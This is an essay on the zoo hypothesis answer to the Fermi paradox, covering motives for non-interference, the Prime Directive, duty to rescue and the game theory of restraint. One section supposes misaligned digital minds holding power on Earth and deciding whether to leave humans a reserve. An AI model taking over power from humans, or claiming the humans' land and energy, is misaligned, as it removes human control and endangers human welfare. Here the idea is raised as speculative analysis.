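# The zoo hypothesis and whether digital minds would preserve a human reserve

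## The Fermi paradox and the idea of a protected Earth

The zoo hypothesis is one proposed answer to the question of why we see no other technological civilizations if the Galaxy has had room and time for many. It holds that they exist, know of Earth and deliberately avoid contact with it. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (João Pedro de Magalhães, 2015) states the further condition that they are able to reach us. Otherwise, distance would explain the lack of contact. A technological civilization here means any population, biological or not, whose technology others could detect across space. Including non-biological populations matters because people who think about the future of artificial intelligence face a similar question about whether machines that had become far more capable than humans would leave humans somewhere to live.

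### The paradox step by step

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between reasons to expect many technological civilizations in the Galaxy and the absence of any evidence of one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, remarks that this was only a question, and that critics have objected both to the word "paradox" and to giving Fermi the credit.

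Crawford argues that life should be common because planets commonly accompany stars, the universe is very large and very old, and the physics and chemistry that produced life early in Earth's history are the same throughout the observable universe. Technology might still be rare, since it took about 4 billion years to appear here, but Crawford replies that most planets have had longer. Rocky planets in the Galaxy average about 7 billion years old, while Earth is about 4.5 billion. If evolution elsewhere ran at roughly the same pace as on Earth, other technological civilizations would have an average head start of some 2.5 billion years on us. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed pace, which we know from a single case.

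The absence of radio signals is the weaker half of the evidence, as Crawford shows with the Drake equation. The equation estimates how many technological civilizations exist at one time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors for planets, life, intelligence and technology, and then by the average lifetime of a civilization. Crawford makes the most generous assumption possible, that about one civilization arises in the Galaxy every year, and supposes that each lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist today, one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, and our telescopes could easily have missed it. Yet about ten billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, and roughly one star in ten would have hosted one at some time. Even if the true total were a million times smaller, ten thousand civilizations would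 have arisen, any of which might have sent something toward us.

### An Earth that nobody took

In 1975 two writers independently shifted attention from the sky to the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth. One of them, Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, used the label "Fact A" for the observation that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. He sorted the possible explanations into four groups: space travel is infeasible, the extraterrestrials chose not to come, they have not had time, or they came and did not stay.

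Hart thought interstellar travel would be slow but feasible. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would need 88 years to reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars. The crew might sleep through the voyage, or their descendants might finish it. He didn't see fuel as a great obstacle either. If a fusion rocket turned a third of the energy it released into motion, a ship would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and later brake.

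To test whether aliens had had enough time to reach Earth, Hart imagined a civilization sending expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light years, with each colony later sending out expeditions of its own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that, and Hart rounded up to 2 million years. Lack of time could therefore explain the absence of aliens only if the first starfaring species had appeared less than 2 million years before humans, which Hart called a remarkable coincidence in a Galaxy about 10 billion years old.

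These figures may be too optimistic. Brin's (1983) survey of the controversy, *The 'Great Silence'*, assumed slower ships and shorter hops and estimated that populating the Galaxy would take about 60 million years. That is still only about a fortieth of the head start Crawford calculates, so the conclusion does not depend on Hart's optimistic assumptions about rockets.

Hart argued that early visits to Earth would not resolve the paradox, because one would still have to explain why nobody came later and settled. The remaining explanations, including the zoo hypothesis, are that extraterrestrials chose not to settle here. Hart rejected all of these because the choice would have to hold for every species at every stage of its history, a requirement known as uniformity of motive. He concluded that we are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy.

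David Viewing reasoned from similar premises that either intelligent life is much rarer than people commonly believe, or our planet lies in a region that someone has "artificially preserved in a 'natural' state". Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch later described the choice as "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilizations have been very rare or that ours is the only one that has ever existed. Crawford leans towards rarity, because many independent civilizations would be unlikely to keep to the same rules.

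Both 1975 arguments are forceful because Earth has had a biosphere visible from afar for billions of years, and nobody appropriated it. If somebody had, we would not be here with our own evolutionary history intact. This also weakens the evidence somewhat, because any species that evolves far enough to ask the question will find that its own planet escaped, however many others did not. We therefore cannot infer how often planets escape from an untouched Earth alone. The puzzle is hard to dismiss because Earth is untouched and we also see no settled neighbours in the sky.

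### John Ball's zoo

The radio astronomer John Ball published *The Zoo Hypothesis* in 1973, two years before Hart and Viewing. In the abstract, he wrote that extraterrestrial intelligence may be almost everywhere, and that we can understand its failure to interact with us by supposing that it has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Ball was arguing against colleagues who listened for messages on the assumption that extraterrestrials were trying to talk.

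*The Laboratory Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes passages that set out the argument for the zoo hypothesis. Human civilization has developed so quickly that few others are likely to be at our stage. Most will be far behind us or far ahead, perhaps by a few million years. History on Earth suggests that those that lag will mostly be "engulfed and destroyed, tamed, or perhaps assimilated", so we need to consider only the most advanced, since they will be in control. Yet humans, who control this planet, set aside nature reserves and leave some uncontacted peoples alone. An advanced civilization might do the same, and in a perfect zoo the animals would not know they had keepers.

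Ball uses human history in two ways that are in tension. He cites conquest to explain why only the strongest civilizations matter, and conservation to explain why they might spare us. The analogy doesn't establish which precedent would apply to Earth.

Observing Earth for all of human civilization would be a relatively short project for a much older culture. Nielsen (2015), in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*, points out that the 10,000 years of human civilization would be one percent of the history of a million-year-old culture. One percent of our own civilization's history is a century, and humans already run some scientific programmes that have collected data for longer than that.

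Ball predicted from the hypothesis that "we shall never find them", because extraterrestrial civilizations prefer to stay hidden and have the technology to do so. Detecting a civilization against its will would refute the hypothesis, but no observation could confirm it, because an empty Galaxy would look the same as one whose civilizations were hiding. Hart complained in 1975 that nobody had proposed a scientific procedure for testing the idea. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII*, Ball called the hypothesis "pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant" in his 1973 paper, and added that other unpleasant hypotheses have turned out to be correct.

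In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) later listed ten possible answers to Fermi's question, running roughly from no involvement with us to total control. In the first, no other civilizations exist. In the second, they are more primitive than ours. In the third, they are our equals and suspect that we exist, and in the fourth, they are advanced and would like to talk but cannot get our attention. In the fifth, they know about us and do not care, which Ball thought likely and very unpopular, "for it seems to downgrade mankind's importance". The sixth and seventh are versions of the zoo hypothesis, in which either a few alien scientists study us discreetly or their civilization studies us in some detail without showing itself. The last three are occasional meddling, a laboratory in which we are the experiment, and an omnipotent god. Ball put these three outside science, since beings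 who tampered with our affairs could also tamper with our observations.

In a 2004 revision, Ball leaned towards the sixth answer and compared us to an ant species that the biologist E. O. Wilson knows and cares about but Bill Clinton does not. This version of the zoo hypothesis requires only a few interested specialists and a public that has never heard of Earth. It leaves open what would protect the planet if someone else wanted it.

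### Earlier forms and later variants

The idea predates the term "zoo hypothesis". In the 1930s the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who believed in both extraterrestrials and space travel, suggested that none had visited because humanity was not yet ready. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) traces the notion of watching without interfering to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), though Tsiolkovsky seems to have come first. In H. G. Wells's earlier novel *The War of the Worlds*, the Martians also study humanity closely, but then they invade.

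In "The Human Preserve", an essay published in the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good speculated that "Chief Entities" secretly govern the Galaxy as a kind of zoo, and that without their intervention self-replicating intelligent machines would have overrun it long ago. Ball's version does not include this protection from machines.

Variants of the hypothesis differ mainly in what the extraterrestrials are doing. In the zoo hypothesis itself, they watch us or simply preserve us, and stay out of sight. In the laboratory hypothesis, which Ball raised in the 1973 paper and called "morbid and grotesque", they are running an experiment on us.

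In David Brin's version, which Crawford suggests calling the "nursery hypothesis", older species leave young worlds undisturbed out of respect for what may grow there. Crawford takes this to be Brin's preferred explanation, but the closing passage of Brin's survey, reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984), is more guarded. Brin compares the silence to a nursery in which adults speak softly, though he seems to offer this more as a hope than a finding. In the same passage, he names only two hypotheses as wholly consistent with observation and with a diversity of civilizations, and both are grim: probes that destroy new civilizations, and an ecological holocaust.

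Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis (1987) is based on a prohibition on contact. Milan Ćirković's survey *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) groups it with Ball's zoo hypothesis. The survey describes both as a uniform policy among advanced civilizations of avoiding all contact with newcomers to the "Galactic Club", a single community of civilizations with shared rules.

Baxter (2001), in *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, suggests that we may live inside an artificial universe, perhaps a virtual reality, in which the keepers make space look empty. Baxter estimated that a civilization commanding the energy of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilization, but that no conceivable simulator could contain a human culture spread over about 100 light years. Unlike the other variants, this one therefore has a limit that humans could in principle reach by travelling.

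### Digital minds and a human reserve

In all these variants, someone else holds power over humans. The same relation could arise on Earth without visitors. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, either an AI system or an emulated brain, which is a software copy that works as the biological original does. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Good's essay "The Chief Entities", which the North American AstroPhysical Observatory (NAAPO) hosts online, describes an early and stricter version of this concept, an "ultraintelligent" machine that "can do every intellectual feat better than any man". After the first such machine, humans could leave the design of better ones to it and its successors.

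A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with what its makers intended. Misalignment is separate from ability, so a weak system can be misaligned and a superintelligence might be aligned. Misalignment by itself also does not determine what happens to people, because a misaligned AI might still leave them a reserve. A reserve here means a territory that digital minds holding most of the power leave to biological humans, with enough resources for them to live on.

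Whether extraterrestrials are sparing Earth is a separate question from whether the reasons people offer for such restraint would lead digital minds to leave humans a reserve. The two are easy to confuse, especially since the extraterrestrials may themselves be machines. Crawford speaks of "entities" partly because non-biological ones could be more common than the living things that first built them. Alex De Visscher goes further in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) and proposes that the Galaxy's artificial intelligences may have merged into a network. On this account, they may ignore us merely because contact would be a poor use of resources, or they may hold back on purpose because an AI that humans developed independently could contain algorithms new to them.

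De Visscher's second motive gives distant machines a reason to leave humans alone until humans have built an AI, but it gives that AI no reason to keep humans afterwards.

If astronomers found that an alien civilization was protecting Earth, we would have an encouraging example of powerful minds sparing a weaker species. But an AI built on Earth might not share that civilization's motives, and its circumstances would certainly differ. A civilization spread across the stars gives up very little by leaving one planet among billions alone. Digital minds that arose here would start out on that same planet, and might want the land and energy that humans use.

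We would learn just as little about AI from an empty Galaxy. Hart's objection to the zoo hypothesis is that it requires every civilization to hold back at all times. A human reserve would not need other civilizations' cooperation while they stay away, but it would need the consent of whichever digital minds hold power on Earth. Those minds would not have to hide, as Ball's keepers must, since the people living in the reserve would presumably know who had left it to them. If digital minds did grant such a reserve, that would not be evidence that anyone older had been watching over Earth.

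## Moral and scientific reasons for leaving a younger civilization alone

The zoo hypothesis holds only if older civilizations have a strong enough motive to stay away from Earth. Since nobody has met an extraterrestrial, the evidence about motives consists of arguments, mostly extrapolated from human morality. Brin (2009), in *The Dangers of First Contact*, doubts that older species must be altruistic, because altruism is uncommon in nature. Watson (2026), in *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker*, accepts that aliens may not share our ethics and looks for reasons that any intelligent being could at least understand. Watson considers a hidden probe that watches a younger civilization until the time seems right for contact. To judge whether hiding makes sense, Watson uses preventing harm and promoting benefit as stand-ins for moral claims in general.

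An older civilization might leave a younger one alone for the younger one's good or to learn from it. Strategic motives, such as fear of retaliation, are different and could restrain even beings with no morality.

### Discovery and the permanent pupil

Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, concluded that the Galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. If it is colonized, the colonists' silence needs explaining. Ball quotes Kuiper and Morris's suggestion that complete contact, in which a superior civilization gave us access to all its knowledge, "would abort" our further development.

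The argument is that a society develops by finding things out for itself, and a much older civilization already knows almost everything the younger one could hope to discover. Complete contact would hand over those answers, so an older civilization that values the younger one's development should hold back. Ball agreed for a personal reason. He wrote, "Being a perpetual pupil is not to my liking". He wanted to do research, which to him meant finding something that nobody else knew.

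This argument applies only to complete contact. A visitor could share just a little knowledge, which might speed up discovery. Brin (2016) mocks the idea that ancient astronauts had our ancestors pile up stones for them, and points out that such visitors could have helped far more by giving us glass lenses. With lenses, people could have built telescopes and microscopes and found more to discover. Watson mentions the Islamic world's translation of Greek learning and its later recovery in western Europe, and sees no evidence that either did harm. The comparison is loose, because the Greeks were not millions of years ahead of their readers and could not have answered the questions those readers went on to ask.

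Ball also wrote as someone who enjoys research, but the parents of a child with cancer would presumably take a cure from anyone, and would not much mind that human scientists had missed the chance to find it.

Kuiper and Morris also had a simpler explanation for the silence, which requires no moral motive. According to *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe*, they suggested that others may be ignoring us rather than avoiding us, because an advanced civilization might have no reason to start formal contact.

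### A civilization as a source of knowledge

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques* (Forgan 2016) describes Martyn Fogg's interdict as a ban on contact meant to benefit both us and the older civilizations. The older civilizations would gain information. The economist Robin Hanson summarizes Fogg's motive as keeping "nature preserves" that generate it.

An old civilization may have little left to learn about physics, but it cannot work out in advance what an independent culture will think of. Contact would lead that culture to copy its visitors, so anyone who wants its new ideas should wait for them. Brin's 1983 survey includes a commercial form of this argument, in which making us consumers of information too soon would spoil us as suppliers later. Watson adds that an observer who intervenes can no longer tell how much of a culture's development was its own.

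Hanson objects that an old culture might learn a great deal from the first few independent civilizations but very little from the ten-thousandth. Carl Sagan's *On the Detectivity of Advanced Galactic Civilizations* (1973) raises a related doubt. Sagan expected civilizations far ahead of us to have minimal interest in communicating with us. He estimated that if interest ran out at a lead of about 1,000 years, only about one technical civilization in ten thousand would be accessible to us. But Sagan was writing about communication, and a civilization could study us without wanting to talk to us, as biologists study beetles.

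*Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) raises a different objection, that the zoo hypothesis gives humans a central role, since otherwise the watchers would have nobody to hide from. That would violate the Copernican principle, the presumption that our place in the universe is not special. The objection has force if Earth is the only reserve, but much less if older civilizations treat every inhabited planet the same way.

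The scientific motive could persist despite diminishing returns, because watching might take almost no resources, as in Ball's version with a handful of interested specialists. But diminishing returns limit what an older civilization would give up for the information, so it might stop preserving a planet as a data source once somebody needed that planet for something else.

### Harm that nobody can foresee

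Brin wrote an open letter to any aliens who might be lurking nearby, which Centauri Dreams' *If the Phone Doesn’t Ring, It’s Me* (2008) quotes at length. In it, he grants that they may be silent out of mercy. When human cultures first met, the one with less advanced technology often suffered. A visitor who knows this and cannot predict which gift or remark would do harm has a reason to keep quiet, especially if the harm would be permanent.

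Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, considers the same uncertainty from our side by asking whether humans should send messages to the stars. He argues that the outcome is formally undecidable, connecting it to the halting problem in computer science: no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. He infers that a moratorium on messaging cannot rest solely on a demand for new information. By the same reasoning, a keeper who waited for proof that contact was safe might wait forever. The keeper could still estimate the odds in a particular case, but would have to decide how much risk to accept.

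Watson doubts that the historical record supports so much caution. The harms people have in mind came from conquest, competition over resources and the imposition of religion, all of which depended on force, whereas an exchange of messages does not. Watson concedes that it is hard to find human societies whose contact was purely communicative, and offers the spread of Buddhism into China as an approximate case. Chinese scholars at the time thought that monasticism damaged society, and whether it did is still debatable. Watson also argues more generally that if uncertainty about outcomes were reason enough to avoid contact, no one could ever contact anyone.

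Ball thought the danger was small for another reason. Cultures must be fairly close in age to exchange memes, the units of culture that pass from mind to mind, and perhaps no civilization in the Galaxy is close enough to ours. This is hard to reconcile with his fear that we would become perpetual pupils, because another civilization can teach us only if ideas can pass between us, and some of those ideas may do harm.

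In his letter, Brin asks the merciful aliens whether they are sure we are so fragile, or might be rationalizing a decision made for other reasons. He also proposes an easy test, which is to join internet discussions anonymously, where people would take them for harmless eccentrics. A keeper who had never tried this or something similar could hardly claim to know that contact would hurt us.

### The Prime Directive and self-government

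In *Star Trek*, the United Federation of Planets has a rule, the Prime Directive, that forbids its starship captains to interfere with less advanced societies. Varoufakis (2025), in a work also titled *Star Trek*, reads the rule as a radically anti-imperialist principle, and recalls that NBC broadcast an episode featuring it in February 1967, hours after American aircraft bombed the port of Haiphong in Vietnam. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity*, credit the series with popularizing the idea behind the zoo hypothesis.

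*Star Trek's 'Prime Directive' is stupid* (Dvorsky, 2007) describes the rule as covering every society that has not yet built ships with warp drive, the series' faster-than-light engine. Nobody may tell such a society about advanced technology or alien life, and nobody may improve its condition, even in secret. Watching is allowed, and Wikipedia's *Prime Directive* mentions hidden observation posts and officers disguised as locals.

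The moral case for the rule is that a society has a right to decide its own course. A far more powerful visitor would end up deciding for it, whatever the visitor intended. The visitor should therefore stay away until the two can meet on roughly equal terms.

Watson answers that cultures influence one another all the time without losing their self-government. Japan took over much of Chinese culture and later much of European culture, and Ethiopia adopted Christianity. On Watson's account, influence violates self-determination only when it involves compulsion, and a society that can ignore a message is not compelled. A keeper who stays silent has already made a decision on that society's behalf. Watson does see a problem with consent, because people who accepted contact might later say they had been in no position to judge the consequences. Watson proposes that the probe assess their competence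 first. The keeper would then be judging who is fit to choose, as colonial administrators did with the peoples they ruled, and that is hard to square with a principle of self-government.

Dvorsky calls the warp-drive threshold social Darwinism, because it treats any society that destroys itself before developing warp drive as undeserving of membership. The threshold is also an odd test of moral standing, because if people have a right to govern themselves, they had it before they developed spaceflight.

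Some defences of non-interference appeal to a society's "natural" development. Dvorsky considers this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that something is good because it is natural. Fogg later attacked a similar idea in *The ethical dimensions of space settlement* (2000), arguing that a strict ethic of preservation is untenable because it treats human culture and technology as outside nature, even though natural selection produced them. By that reasoning, a visiting starship is natural too, which removes one objection to interfering with a young society, whether to help it or to conquer it.

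Captain Jean-Luc Picard, one of the series' main characters, defends the directive by claiming that interference has invariably ended in disaster. "Invariably" is too strong, and a rule justified by its results should allow exceptions when staying away would lead to worse ones. According to Decker (2015), in *Going Where No One Has Gone Before, Gingerly*, the ethics writer Janet Stemwedel came to a similar view after weighing autonomy and consequences, finding the directive valuable as long as nobody enforces it without exceptions. The series has an exception for "Omega particles", which are so dangerous that a captain may interfere with any society that creates them, but this exception doesn't let a captain help a society that is merely dying.

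### The nursery

In the nursery passage reprinted by Science Frontiers, Brin also suggested how older species might have learned to keep quiet around younger ones. One noble, long-lived race might have appeared early and taught later spacefaring species to respect the hidden potential of life, though Brin did not accept that older species would necessarily be wiser than we are. His survey also mentions that beings who had come to prefer living in space might cherish young worlds and leave them undisturbed.

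The argument is that a young species, or a planet that has yet to produce one, may become something of great value that nobody can foresee, and that early disturbance could prevent this. Mature species should therefore protect it until it has grown up. Brin's *Xenology* lists a version of the zoo hypothesis in which others quarantine us until we reach social maturity.

If the zoo hypothesis is true, older civilizations left Earth alone for most of the time that it had life but no society. Respect for potential can explain this, because even a planet of microbes has potential. Scientific interest can too, because such a planet is worth studying. Respect for self-government and the fear of making us pupils cannot explain it, because there was no society to govern itself or be taught.

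The weak point in the case for leaving a younger civilization alone until it matures is that the keeper decides what counts as maturity. The younger civilization cannot appeal because it does not know that anyone is testing it. Human children at least grow up among adults and can see what they are supposed to become. Adults also intervene when children need help, such as by fetching a doctor when a child falls ill.

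### The duty to rescue

According to Watson, the principle behind this expectation is that you should prevent harm to someone if you can do so without significant loss to yourself or others. Philosophers usually illustrate this with a passer-by who could save a child from drowning in a shallow pond and would only get their clothes wet. Most people think that walking on would be seriously wrong, even though the passer-by did not push the child in.

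A keeper seems to be in the same position. It knows about our plagues and genocides because it watches us. It can probably stop at least some of them, because its technology is far beyond ours, and doing so would often take a trivial share of its resources. If it does nothing, it seems to share the blame. Watson expects the victims to regard such a watcher as culpable and perhaps as effectively hostile.

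A second version of the argument uses no moral premise. If an older civilization can prevent a harm to a younger one only by giving up something else, and does not prevent it, then it prefers keeping that thing to preventing the harm. The victims might come to understand the choice if it was made to preserve their own independence, but they are less likely to forgive it if it was made to preserve a clean set of observations.

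A keeper that enforces a ban on contact with Earth is more than a bystander, because it also stops others from helping. It is like a passerby who ignores someone drowning in a pond and also holds back the lifeguard, and so takes part in the death. Turning away every other visitor keeps out those who would have brought medicine as well as those who would have brought guns.

One argument against rescuing a younger civilization is that rescue has no natural stopping point, and that a society saved from every misfortune would soon manage nothing for itself. In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future*, the Toronto professor Allen Tough expected advanced extraterrestrials to want to help us, and divided that help into three kinds: instant intervention against a nuclear holocaust or other imminent catastrophe, long-term work on grave dangers, and improvements to parts of life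 that are not dangerous. Under this division, a keeper could accept a duty to prevent catastrophes and still leave our schools and parliaments alone.

A sufficiently advanced keeper could often help in secret, which weakens another objection to rescue, that it requires contact and so risks dependence and unforeseen harm. In the film *Star Trek Into Darkness*, the crew sets out to freeze an erupting volcano before it can destroy a civilization, and the inhabitants need never learn who saved them. Secret help passes on no scientific knowledge, so it doesn't turn the younger civilization into a pupil of the older one. Most of the arguments for silence therefore don't justify inaction, although the two are easily confused because the Prime Directive requires both.

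### A pandemic watched from orbit

In "Dear Doctor", an episode of *Star Trek: Enterprise* that Dvorsky recounts angrily, a species called the Valakians asks the ship's crew for help with a disease that has killed over 12 million of them in a year. The ship's doctor works out that the disease is genetic and will make them extinct within 200 years. He then finds a cure, but persuades the captain to leave without sharing it, because a second species on the planet, the Menk, is immune and seems to be evolving towards greater intelligence.

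The disagreement is clearer in a simpler case, in which observers orbit a planet whose inhabitants do not know about them. A pandemic is spreading on the planet, and the observers have a cure that they could deliver openly or in secret.

A consequentialist judges an act by its outcomes and would compare the expected losses. Suppose the disease will kill 5 percent of the population, and open contact has some probability *p* of destroying the society and everyone in it. If only people now alive count, the expected loss from contact is *p* times the population, so contact is the better choice if *p* is below 5 percent. The threshold is much lower if the observers also count the descendants who would never be born after a collapse. But when the disease would kill everyone, as it would the Valakians, even a large risk of collapse is no reason to stay away. Secret delivery removes most of the risk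 in either case.

The Menk's prospects complicate this calculation but do not reverse it. A consequentialist could in principle include them, but the doctor weighed a guess about future evolution against nearly certain deaths. Dvorsky adds that it makes no ethical sense to favour one sentient species over another for its supposed genetic promise, and compares the doctor's decision to refusing to "interfere" with cystic fibrosis.

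Defenders of rights disagree about whether the observers must help. On a strict view, rights only forbid harming or coercing others, so the observers may help but violate nobody's rights by watching. On a more generous view, a person in mortal danger has a claim on anyone who can easily help. The society's right to govern itself does not cancel this claim, because the individual patients are the ones whose lives are at risk, and few of them would have agreed to die for their culture's independence. The Valakians had asked for treatment, so refusing it cannot count as respect for their choice. In the orbital case, the inhabitants cannot ask because the observers are hiding. The observers could reveal themselves and let the inhabitants decide, or they could treat them secretly and presume consent, as surgeons do with an unconscious patient. A defender of rights has reason to prefer the open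 offer, since secret treatment means acting on people's bodies without ever telling them.

A paternalist acts on their own judgement of what is good for others, so they give consent less weight and would send the cure to the planet. Parents may let a child fall off a bicycle because the child will learn from it, but they would have the child treated for meningitis. A paternalist could defend waiting only if the survivors would gain enough from beating the disease unaided to outweigh the deaths. That might justify a short delay for a mild illness. But paternalism justifies too much. An observer who may medicate a planet without asking may also decide that its inhabitants would be happier with a different diet or government.

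None of the three views requires the observers to do nothing. Genocide is a harder case than disease, because the observers could deliver a cure unnoticed and leave nobody worse off, but to stop a massacre they would have to disarm or defeat the killers, which means using force and probably revealing themselves. Watson's defence of contact explicitly excludes coercion, so it can't justify this kind of intervention. A duty to intervene might still hold if the killing were on a large enough scale, but the rescue would no longer be easy.

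If keepers were watching during the Black Death and the Holocaust, they let both happen. This is some evidence against a zoo run by beings who care about individual humans and accept a duty to rescue them. It is much weaker evidence against keepers who care only about the survival of the species, or about their data. Keepers might step in only to prevent catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended without nuclear war, but diplomacy and luck would explain that outcome just as well as intervention would.

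### Valued for ourselves or as specimens

The scientific motive gives a keeper no reason to accept a duty to rescue, and it also permits interference. *Aliens on Earth* (2012) points out that the watchers, meddlers and experimenters on Ball's list all seek knowledge. A keeper with the same goal could therefore turn its zoo into a laboratory as soon as it expected to learn more from experiments than from watching. A careful researcher with thousands of inhabited planets to compare might introduce a new disease or a new religion on some and leave others untouched as controls, in which case Fogg's motive would protect only the controls.

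The same motive can permit culling. Watson lists "hygiene" among the possible defences of non-intervention. On this view, cultures that cannot overcome an obstacle may fail and be replaced by more adequate ones, while a rescued culture might keep the fault that endangered it and later cause trouble for its neighbours. Watson's keeper only lets the culture fail, but if the aim is to maintain a healthy collection, it is hard to see why the keeper should not remove a dangerous specimen directly.

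Leaving a civilization alone can serve science even if that civilization goes extinct. Nielsen imagines alien scientists arriving at an Earth where nuclear war had ended civilization in 1962. From the craters, airfields and dead satellites, they reconstruct a society that had nuclear reactors and mainframe computers but no integrated circuits. They might regret not seeing how it would have developed, but a rescue would have contaminated the record, and the ruins are themselves informative.

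Human researchers have withheld help from people in order to study them. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from several hundred Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, so that it could record the course of the disease. It continued to do so after penicillin had become the standard cure, and it deceived the men about the study's purpose.

Moral and scientific motives also give different reasons for concealment. A keeper who hides for our benefit ought to come out, and explain why it hid, once hiding no longer benefits us. A scientist hides because people behave differently when they know someone is watching, so it would still need to hide after our civilization matured.

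Scientists can accept limits on what they do to their subjects. *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* suggests that whether alien research damaged primitive individuals would depend on the advanced civilization's laws on their treatment, and that some visitors might seek us out simply for fun. Curiosity alone would not produce laws to protect the subjects. Someone in that civilization would have to think that what happens to them matters, apart from what researchers learn.

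## Game theory of restraint and enforcement

Many civilizations might leave Earth alone out of moral respect or scientific curiosity, but the zoo hypothesis is true only if they all do, including any that care only about their own survival and wealth. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps work out when such civilizations would hold back.

### Uniformity of motive

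Hart argued that a motive for staying away from Earth can explain the absence of visitors only if every civilization holds it at all times. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega, for example, might have been too absorbed in spiritual contemplation to visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but keener to travel a thousand years later. Hart added that a cause that works 90 percent of the time is still insufficient, because only one civilization had to choose to settle here.

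Suppose *N* civilizations can reach Earth and each independently abstains from interfering with probability *p*. The probability that all of them abstain is *p*ᴺ, or about 0.7 percent when *p* = 0.99 and *N* = 500. For an even chance that all 500 abstain, *p* would have to be about 0.9986, so each civilization could have only about one chance in 700 of interfering. If each reconsidered the matter a thousand times, with independent results, there would be 500,000 decisions. For an even chance that none led to interference, the chance of interference per decision could be at most about 1.4 in a million.

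*N* may also be larger than the number of civilizations. *SETI From the Perspective of Intercivilizational Politics* argues that many solutions to the Fermi paradox wrongly treat a civilization as a unified rational actor, when contact would more likely come from one of its many political and social institutions. Crawford points out, for example, that the principles human astronomers have drafted for handling a detection are voluntary and unenforceable. If other species are like us in this respect, *N* should count everyone with a ship or a strong transmitter.

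In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), Wright, Mullan and colleagues gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to explanations that rely on one typical pattern of alien behaviour. Their examples include species that lose interest in travel, destroy themselves, disappear into computer simulations or refuse to admit immature newcomers to an interstellar club. Crawford doubts the zoo hypothesis for the same reason.

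### When the choices are not independent

The figure of 0.7 percent assumes that civilizations decide independently, which may be false. Suppose that, with probability *r*, some common cause makes everyone abstain, and that otherwise each of *N* civilizations abstains independently with probability *p*. The probability of silence is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*ᴺ, which can never fall below *r*. If *r* is 20 percent, the probability of silence is at least 20 percent whether there are 500 civilizations or a million. The objection to the zoo hypothesis therefore depends on a common cause being unlikely.

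One possible common cause is the difficulty of expansion, which physics imposes on everyone. In the simulations of *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), civilizations filled the galaxy only if each inhabited planet founded more than about three colonies. Below that number they died out or stalled. In one run, a dominant civilization left a small one alive because the dominant civilization's planets had run out of colonization attempts or had no suitable worlds nearby. The paper counts this as support for the zoo hypothesis, but the dominant civilization did not choose to spare the small one, whereas Ball's keepers could come and choose not to.

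Shared self-interest is another possible reason for restraint. In *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane argues that an extraterrestrial civilization, whatever its ultimate goals, would share the instrumental goals of other intelligent agents: to preserve itself and acquire resources. If that is right, motives are more uniform than Hart assumed. But wanting resources is a reason to take planets, and it favours restraint only where taking them is dangerous or not worth the effort.

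A shared culture would favour restraint more directly. The elder race in the Brin passage reprinted by Science Frontiers would be a common cause in this sense, because later species would have learned respect for young worlds from it. A culture could make a difference without reaching every civilization. If 500 civilizations formed five groups, each of which decided as a unit with *p* = 0.99, the probability of silence would be 95 percent. Forgan's simulations usually produce several such groups and seldom a single Galactic Club. But a group decides as a unit only if it can make its members comply, and Forgan expects social norms between species that evolved separately to require policing.

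### Enforcement across light years

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, expected a ban on contact to be enforceable only if a single civilization has Earth within its range or a universal treaty forbids its signatories to interfere. A treaty also has to reach civilizations that have not yet signed it. Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) points out that a zoo needs clear markings to keep other civilizations out. These would have to be readable by a species that had just built its first starships but go unnoticed by astronomers inside the reserve, who might be only a few centuries behind.

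Suppose everyone knows the rule. A civilization that breaks it makes a one-off gain *g*, perhaps from a planet it takes or from trade with the natives. The others respond by making it worse off by *L* in every later period, for instance by cutting it off from trade or raiding its colonies. The violator discounts the future, so it weighs a loss one period away at only δ times a loss today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. If the punishment begins after *D* periods and never ends, its total cost at the moment of the violation is δᴰ*L* + δᴰ⁺¹*L* + δᴰ⁺²*L* and so on, which adds up to δᴰ*L*/(1 − δ). The threat therefore deters the violation only if

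*g* ≤ δᴰ · *L* / (1 − δ).

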